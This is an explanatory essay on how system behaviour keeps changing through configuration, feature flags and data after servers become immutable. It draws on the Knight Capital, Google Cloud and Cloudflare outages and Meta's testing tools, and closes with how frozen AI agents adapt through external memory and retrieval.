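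Hodgson argues that the problem is less serious than testers might fear, because most flags don't affect one another and most releases change only one. He recommends testing the combination a team expects to use in production, and the same combination with the newly released flags off, in case the team has to reverse the release. Many teams also test with every flag on. Testing these three combinations out of about a million seems sensible for planned changes. But flags are also used in emergencies, and an engineer who switches off five features to save an overloaded site may well create a combination that nobody has ever run.

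Meta's largest app had 26,770 adjustable values, and 69% of them, roughly 18,500, were on/off flags. The number of possible combinations of those flags has more than 5,500 digits. No test suite could cover more than a tiny fraction of them, although nearly all will never occur and many of the flags surely depend on one another.

### How a reused flag cost Knight Capital \$460 million

On 1 August 2012, a flag switched on code that the American broker Knight Capital had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight, which then accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than \$460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, describes what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay \$12 million to settle, without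 admitting or denying the findings.

Knight ran a program called SMARS on eight servers. It filled large "parent" orders by sending smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. SMARS still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had last used in 2003. Power Peg relied on a function that counted the shares traded so far and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that function to a different part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would send child orders without stopping if it was turned on.

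In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders that would begin on 1 August. Knight intended this code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once activated it. What the flag did now depended on which code read it:

| Code on the server | Flag set to "no" | Flag set to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Ordinary trading | Power Peg |
| New | Ordinary trading | The new retail programme |

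A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders long after it had filled the parent orders. Within about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders had led to about 4 million trades involving more than 397 million shares.

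Building all eight servers from one image would have prevented the technician's mistake. Nobody would have copied code to each machine by hand, and once the replacement was complete, no server with the old code would have remained to receive the orders. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the deployment could also have prevented the disaster.

Identical servers would not have prevented Knight's next mistake. While looking for the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so those servers started running Power Peg too. A team with immutable servers could make the same mistake, perhaps faster, by returning to the previous image. Orders would still carry a flag whose meaning had changed since engineers built that image. The shop had the same problem when it went back to image 41 and found that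 the database column had a new name.

The deeper faults were in the software and in Knight's controls. An image containing Power Peg would have copied it to every new server from 2003 to 2012, along with the damage done to it in 2005. Replacing servers would not have supplied the safeguards Knight lacked either, such as a check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, or an automatic halt when the firm's total exposure passed a limit. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had acted on them by the time the market opened at 9:30.

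### Why old flags pile up

Engineers call a flag stale when it no longer serves a purpose, usually because they have released its feature to everybody or abandoned it. Most flags should not last long. Hodgson says a flag that hides unfinished work should last a week or two, and one that runs an experiment should last from hours to weeks. But a flag that gives paying customers extra features may need to stay for years, and operators may keep a few "kill switches" almost indefinitely so that they can turn off inessential features when a site is overloaded.

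In practice, flags outlive their purpose. Teams create many of them because they are useful and easy to add, but the work of maintaining them comes later and often falls to someone else. InfoQ (2020) reported that Uber's engineers came to manage more than 6,000 flags, that developers had little incentive to clean them up, and that flags lost their owners as staff moved around.

It is also hard to tell whether a flag is stale. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) explains that a flag switched on for 100% of users may no longer be needed, or it may be a kill switch that somebody will need during the next outage. The flag's value is the same in both cases. Much as with an old snowflake server, the team needs someone who remembers why the flag exists, and that person may have left the company.

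Developers have to read, build and test code that no user reaches. Barik and colleagues also warn that an error in the flag system could make this code run again, which is similar to what happened at Knight.

Uber wrote a program called Piranha to delete stale flags. Every week it takes a list of flags that nobody has changed for a set period, such as eight weeks. For each one, it drafts an edit to the source code that treats the flag as fixed at its final value and removes the code that can then never run, along with its tests. If the shop had finished releasing its new checkout page, the edit would delete the flag and the old page. Piranha then sends the edit to the flag's author, who can accept it, change it or reply that the flag is still needed. Uber had removed about 2,000 flags this way by March 2020. Many developers were slow to respond, so Uber wrote another program to remind them.

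Deleting a flag puts the choice back into the image and halves the number of possible combinations, from 1,048,576 to 524,288 in the example with 20 flags. Hodgson also recommends keeping flag settings with the source code where possible, so that changing one requires a new release. The team can then see how every flag was set in any earlier version and recreate that version. This works for a flag that hides unfinished code, but not for a kill switch, which operators must be able to use within seconds.

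## Did behaviour still drift once the servers were fixed?

Yes. Systems went on changing their behaviour while the software on their servers stayed the same, and several large outages began that way. But nearly all the public evidence concerns changes that somebody had recorded, which matters because people use the word "drift" for at least three different problems:

- Unrecorded change on servers, which is configuration drift in Martin Fowler's sense. Somebody edits a settings file by hand on one of the shop's web servers and tells nobody.
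- Unrecorded change in external stores. Somebody corrects a price directly in the shop's database and leaves no note of who did it or why.
- Recorded change whose effects nobody foresaw. An engineer lowers the free-delivery threshold through the proper system, a colleague approves it, and the checkout page crashes because of an old bug that no earlier threshold had triggered.

Replacing the servers removes the hand-edited file but not the price or the threshold. With a better log, engineers could explain the price, but the log already contained the new threshold when the page crashed.

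### What Google and Facebook counted

Google's engineers use a standard form for postmortems, the reports they write after an outage. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* lists the eight most common triggers in a sample of thousands of these reports from 2010 to 2017:

| Trigger | Share of outages |
|---|---|
| Binary push (a release of new software) | 37% |
| Configuration push | 31% |
| Change in user behaviour | 9% |
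| Processing pipeline | 6% |
| Change by a service provider | 5% |
| Performance decay | 5% |
| Capacity management | 5% |
| Hardware | 2% |

A push is a deliberate release, so about two-thirds of these outages began when Google released something. Google's staff could identify the release afterwards, so most of these outages presumably involved recorded changes whose effects nobody foresaw. The table has no category for unrecorded changes, so we can't tell how many there were.

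Google also lists the top five root causes. Software comes first at 41%, and failures in the development process come second at 20%. Configuration isn't on the list. It seems that new settings often triggered outages by exposing existing faults.

Nor can we tell from these figures whether a configuration change is riskier than a software release, because Google doesn't give the number of either. If $N_b$ is the number of binary pushes and $N_c$ the number of configuration pushes, the risk of one configuration push relative to one binary push is

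$$\frac{31/N_c}{37/N_b} \approx 0.84 \times \frac{N_b}{N_c}.$$

A configuration push would be slightly less likely than a binary push to trigger an outage if the two were equally common, and about a twelfth as likely if there were ten configuration pushes for every binary push.

Facebook's share was lower than Google's. According to BestHub, a website that summarises the 2015 paper by Tang and colleagues, 16% of Facebook's high-impact incidents over three months were related to configuration management. *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) cites the same paper for the same figure but makes the stronger claim that configuration changes induced the incidents. The lower share doesn't show that Facebook was more careful than Google, because it covers only serious incidents over a single quarter, and the two companies may well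 have sorted their incidents differently.

*Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration* (2020) reports that more than half of the misconfigurations in Facebook's high-impact incidents were subtle settings with valid values, so a program that looks for typos or impossible numbers would have accepted them. The paper also describes an outage that began when engineers changed a setting for tracing, which records the path of a request through the system. Because of a quirk in the code, the new value turned on tracing for every request from every user, overloading the web servers and the databases behind them. The engineers had first tried the change on a small test cluster and seen nothing dramatic.

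Newer statements support the same conclusion but are vaguer. The host of a Meta podcast (2026) said there is "a good chance" that the root cause given in the postmortem of a major site outage will be a configuration change. This is an experienced insider's impression, unsupported by a count of outages.

In *Fail at Scale* (2015), Maurer showed that Facebook had substantially fewer incidents at weekends, although traffic stayed about the same all week. In one six-month period, the only two weeks without an incident were Christmas week and the week when employees had to write peer reviews. Most of these incidents were too minor for users to notice. The pattern suggests that Facebook's systems coped well with failing machines but badly with changes by its own staff. It doesn't separate new code from new settings, but Maurer lists rapid configuration changes first among three easy ways to cause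 an incident.

Facebook recorded these changes in a tool called OpsStream, but with thousands of engineers at work, it had too many entries to go through during an outage. To narrow the search, the company's tools printed any recently changed settings that a failed request had read.

The highest figure, about half of outages, comes from the weakest sample. In *Reading postmortems*, Luu searched the web for "global outage postmortem" and counted the outages in the results that configuration changes had caused. He warns that published postmortems aren't representative. He also quotes Jim Gray, a computer scientist who in 1985 attributed 42% of failures to operators' actions, configuration and maintenance together. These figures show that control over settings and releases was a large source of trouble at companies with good records. They don't show that immutable infrastructure moved outages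 from servers into settings, because engineers were breaking systems with settings long before they had server images, and none of the figures compares a company before and after it fixed its servers.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Individual outages show the mechanism more clearly. The cases below come from Google and Cloudflare, whose reports don't describe the affected servers as immutable. The cases are still relevant because in each one, software that had been running normally began to fail when data or a setting changed.

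Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints in full Google's published account of its June 2025 outage. Requests to Google Cloud's services go through a program called Service Control, which checks that the customer may make the request and hasn't exceeded their usage quota. A copy of Service Control runs in each region and reads policies from that region's database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copies the policies between regions almost instantly.

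On 29 May, engineers added new quota checks to Service Control and released the program region by region. Nothing went wrong at first, because no policy in the database used the new checks and so the faulty lines never ran. Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields went into the database and reached every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle a blank field, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

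In the notation of the earlier equation for a server's behaviour, Google had tried out

$$f(\text{new program},\ \text{old policies})$$

in one region after another, and had never tried

$$f(\text{new program},\ \text{new policy}).$$

The old program would probably have handled the new policy too, since the crash happened in code that engineers added on 29 May. Of the four combinations of old and new program and policy, only the new program with the new policy failed, and no stage of the rollout had included that combination.

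Google's engineers were at work within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. They had already built a "red button", a switch for turning off that part of the program, and they finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes. So the outage began and ended with changes made outside the software. The trouble lasted longer in some of the larger regions, up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one, because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they shared. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also taken down its status page.

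This was mostly a recorded change with unforeseen effects. Google knew when it had released the code and when the policy had arrived. It called the blank fields "unintended" without explaining how they got there, although it froze manual policy changes afterwards. Google concluded that a feature flag on the new checks would have let engineers catch the bug in staging, before it reached customers. It also promised to copy global data in steps, with enough time between them to notice a problem.

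### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages quickly and blocking attacks. Its chief executive traced the company's worst outage since 2019 to a change in database permissions (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

One of Cloudflare's products uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model's inputs are about 60 features, or traits of the request, which Cloudflare lists in a file. Bots change tactics quickly, so a database query built a new version of the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to its whole network.

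At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of some underlying tables that they could already reach indirectly. The query that built the file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. This had made no difference while only one set of columns was visible. After the change, the query also returned the underlying table's columns, which added duplicates to the file.

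Cloudflare's proxy, the program that passes traffic between visitors and websites, had set aside memory for at most 200 features, but the new file had more than 200. (Prince writes that the file doubled in size, but going from about 60 features to more than 200 would take more than a tripling.) The newer version of the proxy crashed when it read the file, and visitors got error pages.

The engineers were being careful, in that they were updating the database one part at a time. The query produced a bad file only when it happened to run on an updated part, so every five minutes the entire network received either a good file or a bad one. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the database has the new permissions and the query lands on a random part each time. The chance of at least one bad file among $n$ is

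$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Rolling out the permissions in stages limited how much of the database changed at once, but any bad file still went everywhere. With only a tenth of the database updated, the chance of at least one bad file among the 12 produced in an hour is $1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 72\%$.

It also made the fault harder to diagnose. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for a software bug, and the team suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence. By 13:37 the team was concentrating on the file. At 14:24 it stopped new files from being generated, and by 14:30 an older file was in place and most traffic was flowing. Everything was back to normal at 17:06. The proxy software was the same before and during the outage, so a comparison would not have revealed the cause.

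Customers still on the older proxy saw no error pages, but every request got a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots blocked large numbers of real people. This was the closest thing in these outages to drift in the everyday sense, because the system kept running but silently gave wrong scores.

The permission change was recorded with a timestamp, but nobody had decided to change the feature file. A program rebuilt the file from whatever the database returned, so even a complete log of decisions about bot detection would have had no entry for that morning.

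### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare broke part of its network again for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request in memory to check it for attacks, and the engineers began gradually raising the limit on how much it holds from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

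During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool that day and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off. This second change went through a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds.

To turn the tool off, they used a kill switch for firewall rules. They followed the standard procedure and had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule that ran another set of rules. The older proxy correctly skipped the rule. It then looked for the results of the rules it hadn't run, found none and returned an error. The bug had been in the code for years. As with Knight Capital's reused flag, a new value for a setting made servers run old code that nobody had tested in that situation.

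The failure affected customers who used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. Cloudflare first reported that these customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it handles. A later post in the feed for Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) gives 28% of applications, a different measure. The newer proxy, written in a stricter programming language, did not have the bug.

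This was another recorded change with unforeseen effects. It was especially frustrating because Cloudflare was already reviewing the instant configuration system after the November outage. According to the later post, Cloudflare released new software first to its own employees, then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans, and could withdraw it automatically at any stage. But it sent new configuration to data centres in hundreds of cities at once.

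A configuration change has since disrupted access to AI models in a similar way. On 27 February 2026, according to Google Cloud (2026), engineers changed the configuration of a safety-filtering service that supports all of Google's Gemini models. Some requests then triggered code that overloaded the service, and customers had trouble reaching the models for 1 hour and 58 minutes. Engineers restored the previous configuration and added capacity. Customers got error messages rather than different answers, so the incident is evidence about the models' availability but provides little about their output.

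### Why configuration keeps turning up

Vivid cases like these can mislead. Software engineer Lorin Hochstein considered several explanations in his Surfing Complexity post *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?*, but admitted at the start that he didn't have a good one.

The pattern could be an illusion. Perhaps people remember the outages that involved configuration and forget the others. That could have skewed Luu's web search, but it's much less likely to have skewed Google's table, because Google sampled thousands of internal reports and most of those outages can't have been memorable. Or perhaps configuration changes turn up more often only because engineers make more of them. Hochstein believes neither explanation but gives no evidence against them, and the second seems to me hard to dismiss.

 

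Sun and colleagues note that configuration changes at Facebook were more frequent than code changes. If configuration changes led to only 16% of serious incidents, a single one was probably much safer there than a single code change. This is evidence against the idea that settings are especially dangerous. Behaviour could still keep changing after the servers stop changing, though, because thousands of harmless configuration changes a day also alter what a system does.

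Hochstein finds it more convincing that companies have weaker tools for configuration than for code. Netflix, for example, could release code one region at a time well before it could do the same with settings. At Salesforce, a business software company that had recently had an outage, many systems staged their releases automatically, but engineers still had to stage DNS changes by hand. The Google and Cloudflare outages fit this explanation. Google released its code in stages but copied its policies everywhere in seconds, and Cloudflare similarly staged its software releases but not its settings. Luu also observes that most companies don't test and stage configuration changes as they do code.

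Configuration may also be inherently harder to stage, since a setting such as a worldwide quota is supposed to be the same everywhere. Hochstein isn't sure about this, and there is good evidence that many settings can be staged. According to @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius*, Meta's last check on a new configuration value is to send it to one randomly chosen data centre region out of more than 20. Cloudflare now releases most of its internal configuration changes gradually too. Gradual releases are slower, which matters when the new settings are meant to stop an attack. Engineers also have to stage the right change, as Cloudflare's carefully staged database permissions showed.

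A lack of testing may be another cause. Hochstein has never written a test for a configuration value, and he suspects that many of these problems appear only in production. Software projects already have thousands of tests, but these usually run with default or made-up settings. Sun and colleagues addressed part of the problem by adapting existing tests from five cloud systems to run with the values a company was about to use. In one case, an administrator of the database HBase had raised a setting from 0.1 to 2, although it should have been between 0 and 1. HBase accepted the 2 and ran slowly. An adapted test caught the mistake because it checked how the program behaved with the new value.

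The adapted tests caught the bad configuration in 62 of 64 real failures. The researchers had built them from the versions of the software in which the failures occurred, so the tests could have caught the failures in advance. This suggests that configuration is easier to test than engineers assume, and that many teams haven't tried. But teams have to run a test on each new value before it goes live. A test could have caught Google's blank policy if Google had run it on every new policy, while Cloudflare would have had to test a new file every five minutes.

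Hochstein's last explanation is that mature systems are run mainly through settings. Their builders have moved more and more decisions out of the code, so operators usually change a system's behaviour by changing a setting. He calls this idea clever, "but perhaps it's too clever". It does fit Meta, where thousands of services use configuration management, according to @Scale. If weak tools are the problem, as the other explanation holds, configuration's share of outages should fall as the tools improve. If maturity is the reason, the share could stay high or even rise while the total number of outages falls. Google's table can't show which is right because it combines seven years into one figure for each trigger.

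A reader's comment under Hochstein's post raises another problem: how to classify feature flags. When engineers release faulty code behind a flag that is off, and someone later turns the flag on, the outage looks like a configuration failure even though the bug is in the code. After the June outage, Google said it would put every change to its critical programs behind a flag that is off by default. If another faulty quota check gets through, it will probably fail when somebody turns on its flag, and Google's engineers may then have to count the failure as a configuration push.

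## What was gained if the changing state only moved?

Engineers gained servers they could describe exactly and had fewer places to search when something changed, but the system as a whole still changed. Mark Burgess warned that it would around 2014, when InfoQ brought him together with Chad Fowler and Mitchell Hashimoto. None of the three was neutral, since Burgess had founded the company behind CFEngine, Hashimoto had created Packer, and Fowler had given immutable infrastructure its name.

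### Burgess against Fowler and Hashimoto

Burgess's main objection was that an image determines only a machine's starting state. The machine's later state also depends on "everything that happens to it after it is running", so someone who knows the image version may know less about the machine than they think. He also asked why a server may accept a network address from outside after it starts but not a change from CFEngine, since he counted both as change. In his view, servers stay alike because people clearly model the outcome they want and keep repairing the machines to match it.

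He also had practical complaints. He compared images to microwave dinners because they are hard to inspect and adjust. Rebuilding a machine over a small fault seemed to him like buying a new car because of a flat tyre. When a team deletes a broken server, it also loses the evidence of what broke it.

Fowler became more afraid of a system the longer it ran, because he couldn't be sure it had exactly the right software. He found immutable servers easier to reason about, audit and reproduce. Hashimoto added that they start quickly, because the slow installation work is already done, and that a faulty run of a configuration tool can't damage them later. He also thought tests on them were more accurate, because everything the software needs is already installed. Engineers can label each image with the exact versions of its application and packages, and return to an earlier image if a release goes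 wrong.

The panel disagreed about whether immutable servers make audits easier. Fowler thought they did, while Burgess thought that without a model of the desired outcome, somebody would have to dig through files looking for version numbers. They seem to have had different questions in mind. An image is good evidence of what a team installed, but an auditor also needs to know what the team should have installed. A team can have both by writing a description of the server and building the image from it, which is how Packer and Chef work together.

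Hashimoto conceded that immutable infrastructure can make servers diverge more if a team practises it carelessly. A configuration tool that runs every hour keeps bringing all the servers back to one description, but nothing does that for servers built from images. If the online shop released images 41, 42 and 43 but never finished replacing the old machines, it could end up with five servers on image 41, four on 42 and three on 43. Every server would match its image, but customers would be using three different versions of the shop. Hashimoto's remedy was to replace every server eventually, which he admitted takes discipline that is sometimes hard to enforce.

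### Which claims survive

Burgess returned to the argument in *Locality, Statefulness, and Causality in Distributed Information Systems* (2019), complaining that some authors move state from one place to another and then call the first place stateless. Whether the label fits depends on where you draw the boundary. The shop's web servers are stateless if you look at them alone, but not if you include the database they read on every request.

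Burgess thought people who praised statelessness mostly wanted predictability, and suggested a different principle, "the separation of dynamic scales". Roughly, this means keeping state that changes slowly apart from state that changes quickly. The shop's software might change weekly, its prices daily and its customers' baskets every few seconds. This principle gives a better reason for immutable servers than their name does, because a server image keeps the software separate from the prices and baskets.

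The panel's claims fare differently for a server and for the system around it:

| Claim | One server | The whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to reason about | True of its software and built-in settings | True only if you also know the current settings, flags and data |
| Tests predict what will happen | Largely true of the installed software | Unreliable when live settings or data differ from those in the test |
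| Clear versions | True | True of settings if each release includes them, but not of data |
| Easy rollback | True | False if the old software can't use the new data |

*Immutable Server* was right that rebuilding returns all of a server's elements to a known state, at least when the server starts. Fowler and Hashimoto were right about individual servers, even though Burgess was right about whole systems. Both sides argued mostly from experience. Hashimoto's best example was Vagrant Cloud, a service his company ran. His team replaced every server behind it with no noticeable downtime, although some requests took longer than usual.

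In 2014, Chef concluded more harshly that immutability shows only that you built the software environment correctly in the first place, and that developers can hand over a bad image as easily as a bad program. This is true, but Chef undervalued immutability's effect on everything outside the image.

### Fewer places for a change to hide

On the shop's old servers, an unexplained change could be in any file on any of twelve disks, and anyone who could log in might have made it. Once the servers are immutable, a lasting change has to be in a new image or in one of a few external stores, such as the settings service or the database. Each store can have a team responsible for it, and has an interface, a defined way to read and change its contents, where the team can require approval, run tests and keep a log. These controls would be far harder to apply to every file on every server.

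Meta's tool Venn shows how useful this can be. Before Meta sends a new setting everywhere, it tries it in a series of places, ending with one randomly chosen data centre region, and it tests each change separately. A bad setting might therefore make one region unhealthy for ten minutes, then another, and finally all of them. An engineer gives Venn the places and times of the trouble. Venn looks up which changes Meta was testing at each place and time, and keeps only those that appear in every set:

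$$\text{suspects} = C_1 \cap C_2 \cap \cdots \cap C_n.$$

According to @Scale, an investigation may start with hundreds of candidates. Matching one step of the rollout typically leaves 10 to 20, and matching two leaves one to five. Venn has sped up dozens of investigations. It could not have found a hand edit on a snowflake server, because the log would have had no entry for it.

But a shared store can spread a mistake much further. A hand edit usually broke one server, whereas the bad policy in Google's June 2025 outage reached every region within seconds. Moving state out of servers is therefore an improvement only if the new stores get controls about as strong as those on images, including tests, staged rollouts and quick rollbacks. Companies have often added these controls years late.

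### How far the controls lagged behind

Meta had been testing settings on live servers since at least 2015, but at the start of 2024 only about 5% of its configuration changes went through the region-wide test. A few months later the share was just over 15%. Meta made more than 100,000 changes a day, so up to about 85,000 a day still skipped the test. Most of these came from automated systems, many of which were older than the test and were designed for changes to arrive everywhere at once.

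The test was worth having, since @Scale reports that it prevented at least half a dozen site outages. When an engineer set a timeout too short, logins broke in one region, and Meta stopped the change before it reached the others. Two outages that reached the press in 2024 began with changes that hadn't been tested enough. @Scale doesn't expect the test ever to cover everything, because it takes ten minutes, which is too long for some security settings and for settings that direct traffic away from overloaded servers.

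Cloudflare released software in stages, but it sent settings everywhere at once until after its outages in November and December 2025. Its Quicksilver component delivered a new setting to 90% of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare had built Quicksilver to be fast so that customers could block an attack immediately, and its own engineers used it too.

On 19 December 2025, Cloudflare announced a repair programme, "Code Orange: Fail Small". A Code Orange takes priority over all other work at the company, which had declared only one before. The main aim was to release settings the same way as software. Each team already had to define which measurements would show that a software release was working, how the release would spread, and what to do if it failed.

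Cloudflare announced on 1 May 2026 that it had finished the programme. Its central piece is Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change, releases it gradually while monitoring the network, and restores the old configuration if something goes wrong. A package can hold a data file, like the one in the November outage, or a single control flag, like the one in December. Teams could release settings gradually before, but each needed a lot of work to set this up, and many parts of the network went without it. Snapstone gives a setting some of the advantages of an image, because engineers can now release and withdraw it as a unit.

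Cloudflare also changed what its programs do with configurations they can't read. Under "fail stale", a program refuses the unreadable configuration and keeps using the last one that worked. If the oversized bot-detection file arrived again, the proxy would keep the previous file or, if it had none, "fail open" and let visitors through without the normal bot detection. For some other products it is safer to "fail closed" and stop the traffic, and teams decided this case by case.

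Fail stale has two weaknesses. A program has to detect that the new configuration is bad, so a file in the right format with the wrong numbers would get through. The old configuration may also be dangerous, for example if the new one was meant to block an attack that had just begun. Staged release partly addresses the first weakness, since the effects of wrong numbers may show up in the measurements before the new configuration reaches everyone.

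Cloudflare says the finished work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, because each bad change would have reached a small share of traffic first, but Cloudflare is judging its own repairs. The new process covers only internal changes, and only "in most cases". In December, customers' own changes still spread worldwide in seconds, and the May announcement doesn't mention slowing them down.

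### The outage of 20 February 2026

Halfway through the programme, part of the repair work caused another outage. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, to Cloudflare. Cloudflare announces these prefixes to other networks so that traffic for those addresses is sent to Cloudflare. When a customer wanted to remove a prefix, a Cloudflare engineer did it by hand. This was risky, so the company wrote a task to regularly find and delete prefixes awaiting removal.

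*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains the bug. The task asked Cloudflare's address database for a list of prefixes and included the label `pending_delete` in its request without a value. The program that answered returned only the prefixes awaiting deletion if the label had a value, and all customers' prefixes otherwise. It therefore returned all of them, and the task started deleting them.

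The task ran from 17:56 to 18:46 UTC, when an engineer stopped it. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes, or roughly 22 a minute. At that rate it would have removed every one in about three and a quarter hours. The slow pace protected most customers, but the others became unreachable through those addresses. (Tuber and Trumic put the total duration at 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline, from 17:56 to 23:03, gives 5 hours and 7 minutes.)

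Stopping the task did not restore what it had deleted. Many customers could announce their prefixes again from Cloudflare's dashboard. But for about 300 prefixes, the task had also removed the records that connected them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to send those records back to every machine on the network's edge. As in the shop's rollback, stopping the faulty program was easier than repairing the data.

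Cloudflare's tests missed the bug because they followed the steps a customer would take and never covered the task changing data on its own. The test data also differed too much from the real data. Recovery was slow partly because one database held both what customers had asked for and what the network was doing. Cloudflare planned to take snapshots of that data and release them in stages like software, so that engineers could quickly return to a good one. It was already building the snapshot system when the outage happened. It also planned an automatic cut-off for any process that withdrew too many prefixes too quickly.

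Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, writes that a known risk remains until the fix is ready, however hard people work on it. He adds that removing old data or code is always dangerous because nobody can be completely sure it is unused, and that leaving it in place is risky too. Uber's engineers faced the same choice with stale flags.

### What testing every change costs

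Meta's AutoCanary shows why companies can't simply add more tests. A canary is a trial of a change on a few live servers. At first, Meta's engineers ran canaries by hand. An engineer might put a new setting on one of a service's 12 servers, wait, and compare that server with the other 11. Engineers had to know which services the setting might break, but they often didn't.

AutoCanary does this automatically. It tracks which services read each setting. When someone changes a setting, AutoCanary runs a trial on every enrolled service that reads it. Each service's owner has specified which servers to use, how long to wait and which measurements to check. If any trial fails, AutoCanary blocks the change.

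But every trial sometimes fails by chance. If $p_i$ is the probability that trial $i$ passes when the change is safe, and the trials fail independently, the probability that a safe change gets through all of them is

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

In an example from @Scale, a safe change has an 86% chance of passing three trials, as it would if it passed each trial about 95% of the time ($0.95^3 \approx 0.86$). When Meta enrols three more services, the chance falls to 23%, so AutoCanary blocks more than three out of four safe changes.

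Most of the damage comes from one unreliable trial, number 5. Without it, the chance returns to 76%. From these figures we can work out how bad it was:

$$p_5 = \frac{0.23}{0.76} \approx 0.30.$$

One of the three new trials blocked about 70% of safe changes on its own. The other two were fine, with a combined pass rate of $0.76/0.86 \approx 88\%$, or about 94% each. But even reliable trials block many safe changes when there are enough of them. If each of 100 independent trials passed 99% of safe changes, a safe change would have only a 37% chance of passing them all.

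Meta built Canary Spec Doctor to find the unreliable trials. It repeatedly runs each trial on a setting that no program reads. Such a setting can't break anything, so every failure is a false alarm. AutoCanary then skips any trial that fails this test too often, until the trial improves. This removed, on average, more than 60% of the false alarms in the runs it affected.

Skipping trial 5 also leaves its service without that protection. @Scale reports one large incident that a skipped trial might have caught. But if the trial stays, developers who keep getting false alarms may start avoiding AutoCanary altogether.

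Meta has since had some success in making the checks themselves more reliable. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that every code and configuration change must now pass health checks, and that false alarms are the checks' main drawback. Over one year, Meta cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found the reported rate was only slightly too low.

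One helpful tool lets a service's owner try a new check on the past 30 days of measurements to see which real faults it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. Loosening a check until it never fails would remove the false alarms but make the check useless.

These health checks are configuration too, and they go out of date. An owner may set a sensible limit on errors and move on to other work, while the service gains new features and starts producing new kinds of error. KL and colleagues call this drift, and found that many checks no longer measured what their authors had intended. Most owners had never changed the default check, so Meta gained more by improving it than by helping individual owners write better checks.

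## How does an AI model with frozen weights adapt through external state?

A frozen model adapts when a person or program changes the stored text that goes into its context. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning*, describe this for an AI agent, which is a language model running in a loop with software that lets it take actions, such as searching files or sending emails. Let $\theta_0$ be the model's weights at release, $q$ a task, and $\Xi_t$ the external state when the agent reaches task number $t$. A procedure $I$ builds the context, $c_t$, by selecting material from the external state that suits the task and fits into the space available. The agent's effective policy, which gives the probability of each course of action $\tau$, is then

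$$\pi_t(\tau \mid q) = \pi_{\theta_0}(\tau \mid q,\ c_t), \qquad c_t = I(q;\Xi_t).$$

The policy on the left can differ from one task to the next, although the weights on the right never change. The survey *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same equation.

Suppose the online shop uses an agent to answer customers, and one of them asks whether they can return headphones they have opened. The agent has no notes yet, so the model relies on patterns from its training, and most shops accept returns. A member of staff then adds a note that opened headphones can't go back unless they are faulty. With made-up probabilities,

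$$\pi_{\theta_0}(\text{yes} \mid q,\ \text{no note}) = 0.90, \qquad \pi_{\theta_0}(\text{yes} \mid q,\ \text{note}) = 0.02.$$

The weights file has the same hash before and after. If somebody deletes the note, the probability goes back to 0.90. A customer who asks about "earbuds" may also get the old answer, because the search may not find a note about headphones. A better search procedure $I$ would fix that without changing the weights or the note. To explain an answer, an engineer needs to know what the agent retrieved as well as what was in the store.

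### Where the changes go

An agent's external state is usually spread over several places:

- **System prompts** are instructions that a developer puts at the start of every conversation.
- **Retrieval stores** are collections of documents. A search program finds passages relevant to the task and adds them to the context.
- **Memory files** hold notes about users and earlier work, which the agent often writes itself.
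- **Skill libraries** hold written procedures for tasks that recur, sometimes with small programs attached.
- **Tools** are programs the agent can call, such as a payment service. Their descriptions and results both enter the context.

The numbers that rank these records are also state. In Xu and Wang's system, MemCryst, each stored fact has a score of $(h+1)/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of tasks in which the agent saw the fact and $h$ is the number of those that succeeded. A fact with six successes in eight tasks scores $7/10 = 0.70$. If the ninth task fails, the fact's score drops to $7/11 \approx 0.64$, and another fact may take its place in the context, even though nobody has edited the first fact and it may have had nothing to do with the failure.

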